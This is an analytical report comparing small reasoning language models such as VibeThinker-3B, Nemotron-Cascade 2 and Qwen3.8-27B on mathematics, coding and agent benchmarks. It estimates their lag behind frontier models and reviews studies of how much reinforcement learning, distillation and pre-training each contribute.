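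Marking methods can also differ. Xu and colleagues checked VibeThinker-3B's mathematical answers with both a program and a language model as judge, because a program alone often misjudges the complicated expressions that IMO-AnswerBench requires. They had not used a language model to judge the 1.5B model's answers. A rival model marked by a stricter program could lose points for correct answers written in an unusual form.

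The name LiveCodeBench v6 covers two sets of problems, one with 131 problems from February to May 2025 and another with 454 problems going back to August 2024. Scores are generally higher on the larger set. Sina Weibo tested the 1.5B model on the smaller set and warned that some rivals may have used the larger one. It did not specify which set it used in its report on the 3B model, so part of the rise from 51.1% to 80.2% between the two models may come from a change of problems.

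Independent runs of VibeThinker-3B are hard to find. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, examined the recipe and its evaluation but did not rerun the tests. He calls the scores impressive for a 3B model but cautions that test conditions differed. The LeetCode result comes closest to an outside check because the site itself judged the programs. The evidence places VibeThinker-3B well above other models of its size and close to DeepSeek V3.2, but it is too uneven to rank models a few points apart.

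### What 32 attempts per problem add

Xu and colleagues also report a higher set of scores, which they obtained with a form of test-time scaling called Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR).

The model writes 32 solutions to the problem and extracts from each one its final answer and the five claims the solution most depends on. It then tries to refute each claim and marks it as sound or unsound. A solution's reliability score is the share of its claims marked sound, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with five sound claims gets 1, one with four gets 0.33, and one with three gets 0.08. A program groups the solutions that reach the same answer, adds up their scores, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

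CLR can overturn a majority vote. Suppose ten solutions give the answer 120, each with three sound claims out of five, and three solutions give 144, each with all five claims sound. A simple vote would choose 120, but CLR chooses 144 because it gets a total of 3, while 120 gets about 0.78. No outside checker is involved, so the method works only if the model is better at spotting a false claim than at avoiding it.

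| Test | One attempt | With CLR |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (a Harvard–MIT student contest) | 89.3 | 95.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 |

The gain on IMO-AnswerBench amounts to about 17 problems and puts VibeThinker-3B above DeepSeek V3.2's 78.3%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek V3.2 was tested without CLR, which would probably raise its score too. Raschka also separates CLR scores from ordinary pass@1 scores. The researchers give no score for a simple majority vote over the same 32 answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking claims and how much from trying 32 times. They report no CLR score for programming.

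CLR is still useful for someone who runs a small model on a laptop and is willing to wait. Generating 32 solutions with a 3B model can take less computation than generating one with a model hundreds of times larger.

### Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2

Nvidia took a similar route with a larger model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, which puts it just inside the limit for a small model. It has the same base model as Nvidia's earlier Nemotron-3-Nano, so comparing the two is cleaner than most comparisons because the differences come from post-training.

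The post-training began with large-scale distillation. For the mathematics portion alone, two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's 120B open-weight model wrote 4.4 million worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. Another 816,000 examples covered writing and checking proofs. RL followed in stages, each devoted to one kind of task or a few similar ones. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the stages ran from instruction following through science questions and tool use to programming, and the programming stage used only 3,500 difficult problems.

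Partway through training, Nvidia added a step to recover skills that had declined. For each field, it used the saved version of the model that had done best as a teacher. The student wrote its own answers and the teacher guided it token by token, whereas in ordinary distillation the student copies finished answers. This guidance provides far more information than one reward for the whole answer. On AIME 2025, the student reached its teacher's level within 30 steps, while training with GRPO took longer and reached a lower score.

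| Test | Nemotron-3-Nano (30B) | Nemotron-Cascade 2 (30B) | Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 70.4 | 79.3 | 77.2 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (454 problems) | 68.3 | 87.2 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium difficulty | 3.5 | 27.6 | 23.2 | 17.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 69.2 |

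The new post-training added one point on AIME, nine on IMO-AnswerBench and nineteen on LiveCodeBench. AIME is too easy to show how much these models improved. Nvidia used official scores for rival models when they were available and otherwise ran the models itself, so its comparison is somewhat more uniform than Sina Weibo's.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores higher than VibeThinker-3B on IMO-AnswerBench and LiveCodeBench, and about one problem lower on AIME. The last two rows show its limits. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder programming test, it fails nearly three-quarters of the medium problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in existing software projects, it scores 19 points below a Qwen model of about the same size. This suggests that skill at contest programming carries over only partly to everyday software work.

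The model's gold-medal scores in three 2025 competitions attracted the most attention. When Yang and colleagues gave it the problems, it scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad and 439 of 600 on the International Olympiad in Informatics. It also solved 10 of 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest. Only one open-weight model had reached gold in all three before, and it has 671 billion parameters.

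The two programming results are based on official test cases. The mathematics result is less certain. A co-author who won a gold medal at the 2015 Olympiad marked the proofs, except for one long geometry solution, which a language model marked against a reference answer. The tested model got full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. Its score was exactly the cut-off for gold, so one lost point would have meant silver. The researchers used test-time scaling for the informatics olympiad, so that result does not come from a single attempt.

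### Newer models and everyday programming

Other developers have reported similar gains. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, beat a predecessor 15 times its size on every coding benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. The predecessor appears to be Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture of experts that has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, so it needs much less memory than the larger model but more computation per token.

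In November the American company webAI released TwIL-8B, an IBM base model trained further with SFT on worked reasoning, then RL with GRPO and DAPO, then more RL that rewarded shorter solutions. It scored 88.3% on AIME 2025 and 81.6% on LiveCodeBench, according to Le Fil IA's *webAI lance TwIL-8B, un modèle de raisonnement de 8,8 milliards de paramètres* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents. The training sequence closely resembles the one Sina Weibo used on an Alibaba base model, so the method does not seem to depend on Alibaba's models.

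By autumn 2026 developers were promoting small models mainly on longer programming tasks, in which the model works as an agent that uses tools and edits files. Inkling 2 Mini is probably the strongest release of that season within the size limit. It resolved 48.2% of the tasks in the software engineering test DeepSWE v1.1. Thinking Machines reports this as the best score for any open-weight model below 100 billion parameters, but notes that test setups varied between models. VibeThinker-3B does not compete on these tasks because Sina Weibo did not train it to use tools or work as a programming agent.

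Artificial Analysis gives a fairer comparison, since it runs many models through the same tests. Its Intelligence Index is a broad average that covers more than mathematics and programming. Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B, the successor to Qwen3.6-27B, both scored 20. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task and Qwen3.8-27B about 110,000, but Qwen3.8-27B used 2.8 times as much computation in total because it did more per token.

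On 4 December Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which scored 25 on the same index. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that it also beat Inkling 2 Mini on 11 of 12 published benchmarks and tied on the other. The name indicates 35 billion parameters in total, 3 billion of them active, but Qwen's download page lists 57 billion. Even 35 billion is slightly above the limit used here for small models, although 智东西 reports that the model runs in 18 gigabytes of memory.

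## How far behind the frontier are small models, and on which tasks?

On broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, the best models that fit on one consumer graphics card are roughly six months to a year behind the frontier. The smallest models are further behind on specialist knowledge, and even the best small models complete far fewer long programming tasks than the leading models.

### Measuring a lag in months

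A five-point gap can separate models released weeks apart on one test and a year apart on another, so researchers convert score gaps into time. They find the first frontier model that reached a given model's score and count the months between the two releases. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released on 15 July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In Epoch AI's data, the first frontier model to score that high was OpenAI's o1, with 75% in December 2024. EXAONE was therefore a little over seven months behind on this test.

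How far small models trail the frontier depends on the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure models from different years with one fixed set of benchmarks, because a test that separates the models of one era is too easy for later models and too hard for earlier ones. Scores on composite indexes can also be hard to compare, because their makers change the tests inside them. The computing provider Qubrid gives Qwen3.8-27B a score of 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but the same model scored 20 when Artificial Analysis compared it with Inkling 2 Mini, probably on a revised version of the index. Raschka's comparison uses a separate index that Artificial Analysis designed to keep one scale over time.

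A lag also grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

### Models that fit one graphics card

The only systematic measurement for small models dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months. Epoch first calculated the largest model that fits in the memory of Nvidia's best gaming card. This was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, so Epoch's limit is slightly above the one used here. It then drew one straight line through the best scores over time of models within that limit and another through the best scores of all models, and took the average distance between the lines in months.

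| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of many tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Ratings from users who choose between two models' answers | 12.4 |

The index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three shorter lags are not independent. The longest lag is on LM Arena, the only measure that is not an exam. This fits the researchers' warning that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in ordinary use longer than the tests suggest. However, the LM Arena lag was shrinking, because small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80.

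The size limits are also generous for reasoning models. Epoch AI allowed for 8,000 tokens of working text, which take up about 7 gigabytes of memory. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, which take up about 16 gigabytes and leave room on an RTX 5090 for a model of about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. But Epoch AI also left out models that fit only partly on the card and run more slowly. Including them would shorten the lag a little.

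Epoch AI's running list of studies, *Open-weight models*, had no newer figure for consumer hardware in autumn 2026, but two scores from that year allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35B model that Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a fraction of a point of that score in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it in April, which implies a lag of ten or eleven months. The leading model in late February 2026 scored 12 points higher than Qwen 3.5 Flash, which is also a lag of about ten months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

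The other score is for GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3.8-27B reached 89.2% in August 2026, according to Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 91.9% nine months earlier. Both estimates of the lag fall within Epoch AI's range from 2025. But each is based on a single model, and the index score has a wide margin of error, from 141 to 151.

### Why the lag of open models is a different number

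The lags reported in headlines are shorter. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size were on average four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the frontier. Its previous study, in October 2025, found a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, the researchers found the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open model, allowing for the uncertainty in both scores. When they required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is about seven months, which is closer to the result from the stricter rule.

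Raschka measured lags of two to six months for most large open models on the day their weights came out. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was three months behind by Raschka's measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) had half-seriously forecast that the lag would reach zero that day, by extending its decline on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in a straight line. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

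These figures come from very large models. Small models are further behind the frontier because they also trail the best open models. In February 2026, the 35B Qwen model scored 3 points below Kimi K2.5, then the highest-scoring open model on Epoch AI's index. That gap adds about three months of frontier progress to the lag.

Claims about models that "run locally" can mislead in the same way. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best score for an open model running on a top-end MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index between May 2024 and May 2026. That laptop has 128 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as an RTX 5090. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large open model from June 2026, in roughly 18 months. If he is right, small models are further behind than Epoch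 AI's 2025 figures imply.

### The lag differs from task to task

Xu and colleagues presented VibeThinker-3B on 15 June 2026. How it compares with proprietary models depends heavily on the test. The table compares its scores with those their report gives for proprietary models, and with Epoch AI's figure for o1 on GPQA-Diamond.

| Test | First proprietary model listed with an equal or higher score | Lag (months) |
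|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 10 |
| AIME 2025 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 11 |
| OJBench (hard programming contests) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March to June 2025) | 12 to 15 |
| GPQA-Diamond | o1 (December 2024) | 18 |

These are minimum lags, since a model missing from the comparison could have reached a score earlier. They are also sensitive to small score differences. GPT-5 scored 0.4 points below VibeThinker-3B on IMO-AnswerBench, and if GPT-5 had matched that score, the lag would be ten months instead of seven.

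On GPQA-Diamond, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, or about 139 of the 198 questions. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 82.4%, GLM-5 86.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9%. Size explains only part of the gap, because Qwen3.5-4B, which is barely larger, scored 76.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, near the top of the small range, was only two points below Claude Opus 4.6, a leading Anthropic model from February 2026, on GPQA-Diamond. It was nine points below on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

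The gaps are larger when a model works as an agent over many steps. The table compares Qwen's published scores for Qwen3.8-27B with the highest scores by proprietary models in the comparison Qwen published for its much larger Qwen3.8-Max.

| Test | Task | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Highest proprietary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
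| SWE-bench Pro | Change existing software projects | 53.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 | 80.0 (Claude Fable 5) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 13.3 | 42.2 | Not given | 73.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole project from a description | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 | 69.4 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Small models are improving quickly at coding tasks such as those in DeepSWE, where Qwen3.8-27B tripled its predecessor's score but still completed far fewer tasks than the leading models. About six months after Opus 4.6 was released, Qwen3.8-27B still scored below it on Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo-Bench. It beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but the comparison favours Qwen's model because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models and used the official score for Opus.

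The gap can be much wider on new kinds of agent task. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which AI agents work directly on the parameters of open language models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6, while Qwen3.8-27B, the best open model tested, scored 7.5. The smallest proprietary models in the test scored about the same as Qwen3.8-27B (8.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6.8 for GPT-6 Luna), so being open does not by itself explain its low score.

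Cyber tasks also show a longer lag when the work is longer, though the published measurements cover only very large open models, and small ones would presumably do worse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier on 70 short security tasks. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The researchers could not tell whether it stalled for lack of security skill or because it could not sustain such long work. The US government's CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in this field at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest proprietary ones.

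FrontierMath, one of the harder mathematics tests, is a collection of largely unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Results for small models are scarce because Epoch AI gives priority to models near the frontier in its benchmark collection. For open models of any size, *How far behind are open models* combines FrontierMath with seven other private benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. It measures the time between the first proprietary model and the first open model to cross each score threshold, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. The lag on private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, which could have raised the scores of proprietary models, and because outside companies that host open models for testing sometimes run them with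 faults.

AIME can no longer show differences of this kind. The nine large models with AIME 2026 scores in the comparison by Xu and colleagues all scored between 89.8% and 95.8%, a spread of less than two problems out of 30. The strongest models have moved on from competition problems to research problems that nobody had solved. A 3B model can match a frontier model on AIME and still be far behind it on such research problems. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release one that does, so lags measured against public models can understate how far small models are behind the best systems.

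### Does reasoning take fewer parameters than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain VibeThinker-3B's uneven results with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that solving a checkable problem depends on a limited set of skills, such as searching for a solution, keeping track of constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. A model can reuse these skills on many problems, so they fit in few parameters. Broad knowledge consists of a vast number of separate facts and concepts, each of which takes up parameters, so it requires a large model. On this view, a 3B model can reason as well as a much larger one on checkable problems but cannot know as much. The researchers do not claim that VibeThinker-3B could replace a large general-purpose model.

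The VibeThinker-3B paper reports that test-time scaling, which checked claims across 32 attempts, removed about half of the model's errors on AIME 2026 and HMMT but only 9% on GPQA-Diamond. More attempts help a model catch calculation errors, but they cannot supply a fact it never learned. Thinking Machines similarly found that looping layers improved reasoning but not recall.

Qwen's scores show the same pattern. Qwen3.8-27B beat the previous generation's Qwen3.7-Plus on every text benchmark Qwen published except GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the two that depend most on knowledge. Qwen3.7-Plus is probably far larger, since Epoch AI lists the Plus model of the 3.5 generation at 397 billion parameters.

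Other results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. VibeThinker-3B is 5 points behind GLM-5 on LiveCodeBench but 16 behind on OJBench, although both tests consist of automatically checked programming problems. If reasoning fitted fully into 3 billion parameters, the gap should not grow this much as checkable problems get harder. In Khatri and colleagues' study of RL scaling, a larger model's success rate in mathematics also levelled off much higher than an 8B model's.

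GPQA-Diamond is a weak test of the hypothesis because its questions require both knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.2% on it, above GLM-5's 86.0%, with less than 4% as many parameters. Some of the scores are also doubtful. Xu and colleagues give Microsoft's 14B Phi-4-reasoning-plus a score of 81.9%, but Epoch AI lists the same model at 68.9%.

VibeThinker-3B may also be weak in science because of its training. Its base model was built for programming, and VibeThinker-3B's developers concentrated on mathematics and code. A 3B model trained as intensively on science might close much of the gap to Qwen3.5-4B.

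A fair test would be to train models of, say, 3, 8, 30 and 100 billion parameters on the same data with the same post-training, then measure them without a search engine on hard problems with checkable answers and on recall of obscure facts. The hypothesis predicts that reasoning scores will level off at a small size while recall keeps improving. The hypothesis would be wrong if both kept improving at a similar rate, or if a 3B model matched the largest on recall. Researchers would have to decide in advance which tests count as reasoning, because otherwise they could blame any small model's failure on missing knowledge.

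## How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning itself?

Reinforcement learning (RL) on its own improves most base models, but small models usually gain more from distillation with a stronger teacher. Better pre-training data and longer answers can also raise scores. To separate these causes, researchers have to train the same starting model in different ways and compare the results. Most public evidence of this kind comes from DeepSeek and academic groups, and little from the developers of the highest-scoring small models.

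### RL alone against distillation

The best-known comparison is in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science questions, without a teacher. It trained the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1.

| Test | RL alone | Distilled from R1 |
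|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The gap on AIME is almost eight of the 30 problems. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to train small models, and that training one by RL alone takes enormous computation and may still fall short. But R1 had acquired much of its skill through RL on a 671B model, so distillation gave the 32B model some of the benefit of that RL without repeating the computation.

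RL alone was less effective on smaller models. Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried it on a 7B model and a 16B mixture of experts, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek had more success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specifically for mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is unusually clean evidence for RL because Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 existed, so its training text could not have contained answers from reasoning models. However, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, built on a newer base, scored 55.5%.

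*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. RL beat distillation on base models from 0.5B to 7B. A 32B model trained with DAPO, the GRPO variant, also beat its distilled counterpart, but on GSM8K, MATH and a set of university-level science problems, all easier than AIME. The number of examples from the teacher also matters. A 0.5B model gained nothing from a teacher's solutions to about 1,000 questions, while DeepSeek had used hundreds of times as many examples. Distillation probably works better than RL when the teacher is strong and has solved a very large number of hard problems.

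RL can also beat SFT when both use the same questions. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tested this on abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for a set of facts). One copy of each model learned from fixed, machine-written explanations, and another learned through RL with a reward for correct answers. RL did better on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of 11 with a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The 7B model had already learned to reason from R1, so its gains from RL came on top of distillation.

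### The same RL on ten base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same RL recipe to ten base models. They trained with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, sampling eight answers per question, without a teacher or SFT. The table shows each model's average score on six mathematics tests and its score on one of them, AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts.

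| Base model | Six-test average before | After RL | AIME 2024 before | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
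| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

Every model's average rose, by 9 to 22 points. The models' starting averages varied more than their gains. Among the five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the starting averages ranged from 5.3 to 40.3, and the two that started highest also finished highest. After RL, the 0.5B Qwen model scored above Mistral-7B, which is 14 times its size. Zeng and colleagues point out that Alibaba used a lot of synthetic data to pre-train the Qwen2.5 models, and that the larger ones were already checking their work before RL.

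Some of the improvement on easy tests probably has little to do with reasoning. Base models often keep writing after they answer, and RL teaches them to stop. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score rose from 21.2% to 75.0% after RL, but its AIME score stayed near zero, and many of its longer answers were mixed-language gibberish.

The difficulty of the training problems also had to suit the model. Mistral-7B's training broke down on the harder MATH levels because the model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B improved most on those problems.

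SFT before RL sometimes lowered the final score. After RL, Mistral-Small-24B averaged 49.6 with no prior SFT, 44.6 with 20 steps of SFT on a general instruction dataset, and 34.0 with 4,000 steps. That dataset did not consist of long worked solutions from a reasoning model, so the result is not evidence against the kind of SFT DeepSeek used. But it does show that the gains from SFT and RL can't simply be added together.

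### RL on top of a distilled model

Many small reasoning models combine distillation with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) started from DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model and trained it with GRPO on four graphics cards for at most 24 hours, which cost about $42. They trained one version, Open-RS1, on 18,615 difficult problems and another, Open-RS2, on 7,000 problems of mixed difficulty. A third, Open-RS3, used the same 7,000 problems with a reward that favoured short correct answers.

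| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | AMC 2023 (40) | MATH (500) | OlympiadBench (675) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B model | 28.8 | 62.9 | 82.8 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 83.8 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 85.4 | 52.4 | 55.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 72.5 | 84.4 | 51.3 | 56.3 |

Open-RS3 achieved the result that attracted attention, 46.7% on AIME 2024 against 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Open-RS1 barely improved on that exam. Open-RS2's 30.0% and Open-RS3's 46.7% are exactly 9 and 14 problems out of 30, which suggests that each model made only one attempt per problem. Open-RS3 was not ahead of Open-RS2 on the other tests shown, so luck may explain much of its five-problem lead.

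The gain of eight or nine points on OlympiadBench is more convincing because it was measured on far more problems. But the starting model's scores came from other teams' tests, so differences in how answers were marked could explain part of the gain. The first two training runs also lost accuracy after 150 to 200 steps, so Dang and Ngo kept copies of the model from step 100 or earlier.

DeepScaleR, another RL run on the same distilled model, used more computation than Open-RS3 but averaged 57.0 on the five tests, less than a point higher. It scored 43.1% on AIME 2024 and cost $3,629 by Dang and Ngo's estimate.

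### Reasoning below one billion parameters without RL

A very small model can learn to solve some competition problems without RL. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang et al., 2025) describes a 950-million-parameter model from Meta that scored 15.5% on AIME 2024. OLMo-2, an open 1.48-billion-parameter model, scored 0.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B scored 11.3%, and was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 4.2 trillion for Meta's model.

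The training recipe published by Zhao and colleagues has no RL stage. To choose the pre-training data, they trained trial models with one dataset left out each time and measured how much worse each model became at predicting text about mathematics, code and general knowledge. They then gave more weight to the datasets that helped most. After pre-training, they did mid-training, a shorter round of pre-training on text closer to the target tasks, followed by SFT on 6.2 million examples of reasoning in mathematics, science and programming.

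To separate the effect of pre-training from that of SFT, Meta trained several models for one pass on the same reasoning examples. SFT raised the 1.7B SmolLM2 model from 19.2% to 41.4% on MATH. Meta's own 950M model reached 57.8%, a 16-point lead that came from its different data and design. The results also depended heavily on the subject of the examples. The 950M model scored 57.4% on MATH and zero on LiveCodeBench after training on mathematics examples alone, and 16.2% and 12.0% after training on programming examples alone.

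A co-author's blog post, *Sub-Billion Reasoning Didn't Start with RL*, gives a different account, describing an RL stage after SFT. The paper reports RL only as a separate experiment, in which small models benefited if their pre-training data suited the task. The blog post, too, credits much of the result to the model's design and data.

### Varying one stage at a time

Researchers can't know everything an ordinary base model saw in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They trained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems, such as working out how many animals live in a zoo from a chain of clues. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky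 guess at the final number didn't count.

The models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues then trained them with GRPO on problems of different lengths and measured pass@128. RL did not raise pass@128 on problems within the pre-training range, although single attempts succeeded more often. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems raised it less.

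Whether RL worked in a new setting also depended on pre-training. In a second experiment, the researchers moved the arithmetic into a different kind of story and included only the simplest of these new problems, those with two operations, in pre-training. RL failed to carry the skill over when these problems made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but when they made up 1%, it extended the skill to problems with as many as 20 operations.

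A third experiment divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and RL. Spending 20% on RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20. On these hardest problems, combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8 points. The models were tiny and the task narrow, so the exact percentages may not apply to practical models. Still, the experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than any comparison of released models.

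Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar dependence in a 1.5B Qwen model. They invented an arithmetic puzzle with relabelled numbers that can be solved forwards from the input or backwards from the result. Through SFT, one copy of the model learned the forward method, another the backward method, and a third both. All three then solved about 80% of short problems. After the same RL on longer problems, the forward copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward copy at about 50%, while the mixed copy reached at least 95%. RL taught the mixed copy which method suited which problem, but SFT had supplied the methods, so neither stage accounts for the whole rise.

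### Are the answers simply longer?

RL usually makes answers longer, which could account for some of the gain. DeepSeek tested whether extra text alone could explain R1's lead over GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning. On a set of 2024 mathematics contests, GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the problems with an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% with 8,793. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but barely helped. Even with 64 answers per problem on AIME 2024, GPT-4o rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A long chain of thought can return to an earlier mistake and correct it, which separate short answers can't do for one another. The test rules out extra text alone as the explanation for R1's lead, but it doesn't measure RL's contribution because the two models differ in far more than RL.

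The small-model runs provide better evidence. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 22 points on average, although the answers it completed did not get noticeably longer. In Dang and Ngo's second run, answers shortened to about 2,800 tokens early in training while the AMC score rose from 63% to 80%. They had capped answers at 3,584 tokens, so the model may partly have learned to finish within that limit. Longer answers clearly contribute in some models, including R1-Zero, but RL can raise scores without them.

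### Why VibeThinker-3B can't settle the question

Nobody outside Sina Weibo can tell how much of VibeThinker-3B's success came from RL, because Xu and colleagues published no separate test of each training stage. Their unnamed teacher models may also have been trained with RL. Raschka notes that the researchers did not report the total computing time either, so readers can't compare how much the RL and SFT stages used. Even a score after each stage would not fully separate the effects of RL and SFT, because the self-distillation stage used SFT to pass on solutions that the model had found through RL.

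The origin of teacher models has also become a political dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cited a US official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

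### What share belongs to RL?

Zeng and colleagues trained several of the same base models that DeepSeek used for distillation, so the models' AIME 2024 scores give a rough estimate of how much of the gain from distillation can be achieved with RL alone.

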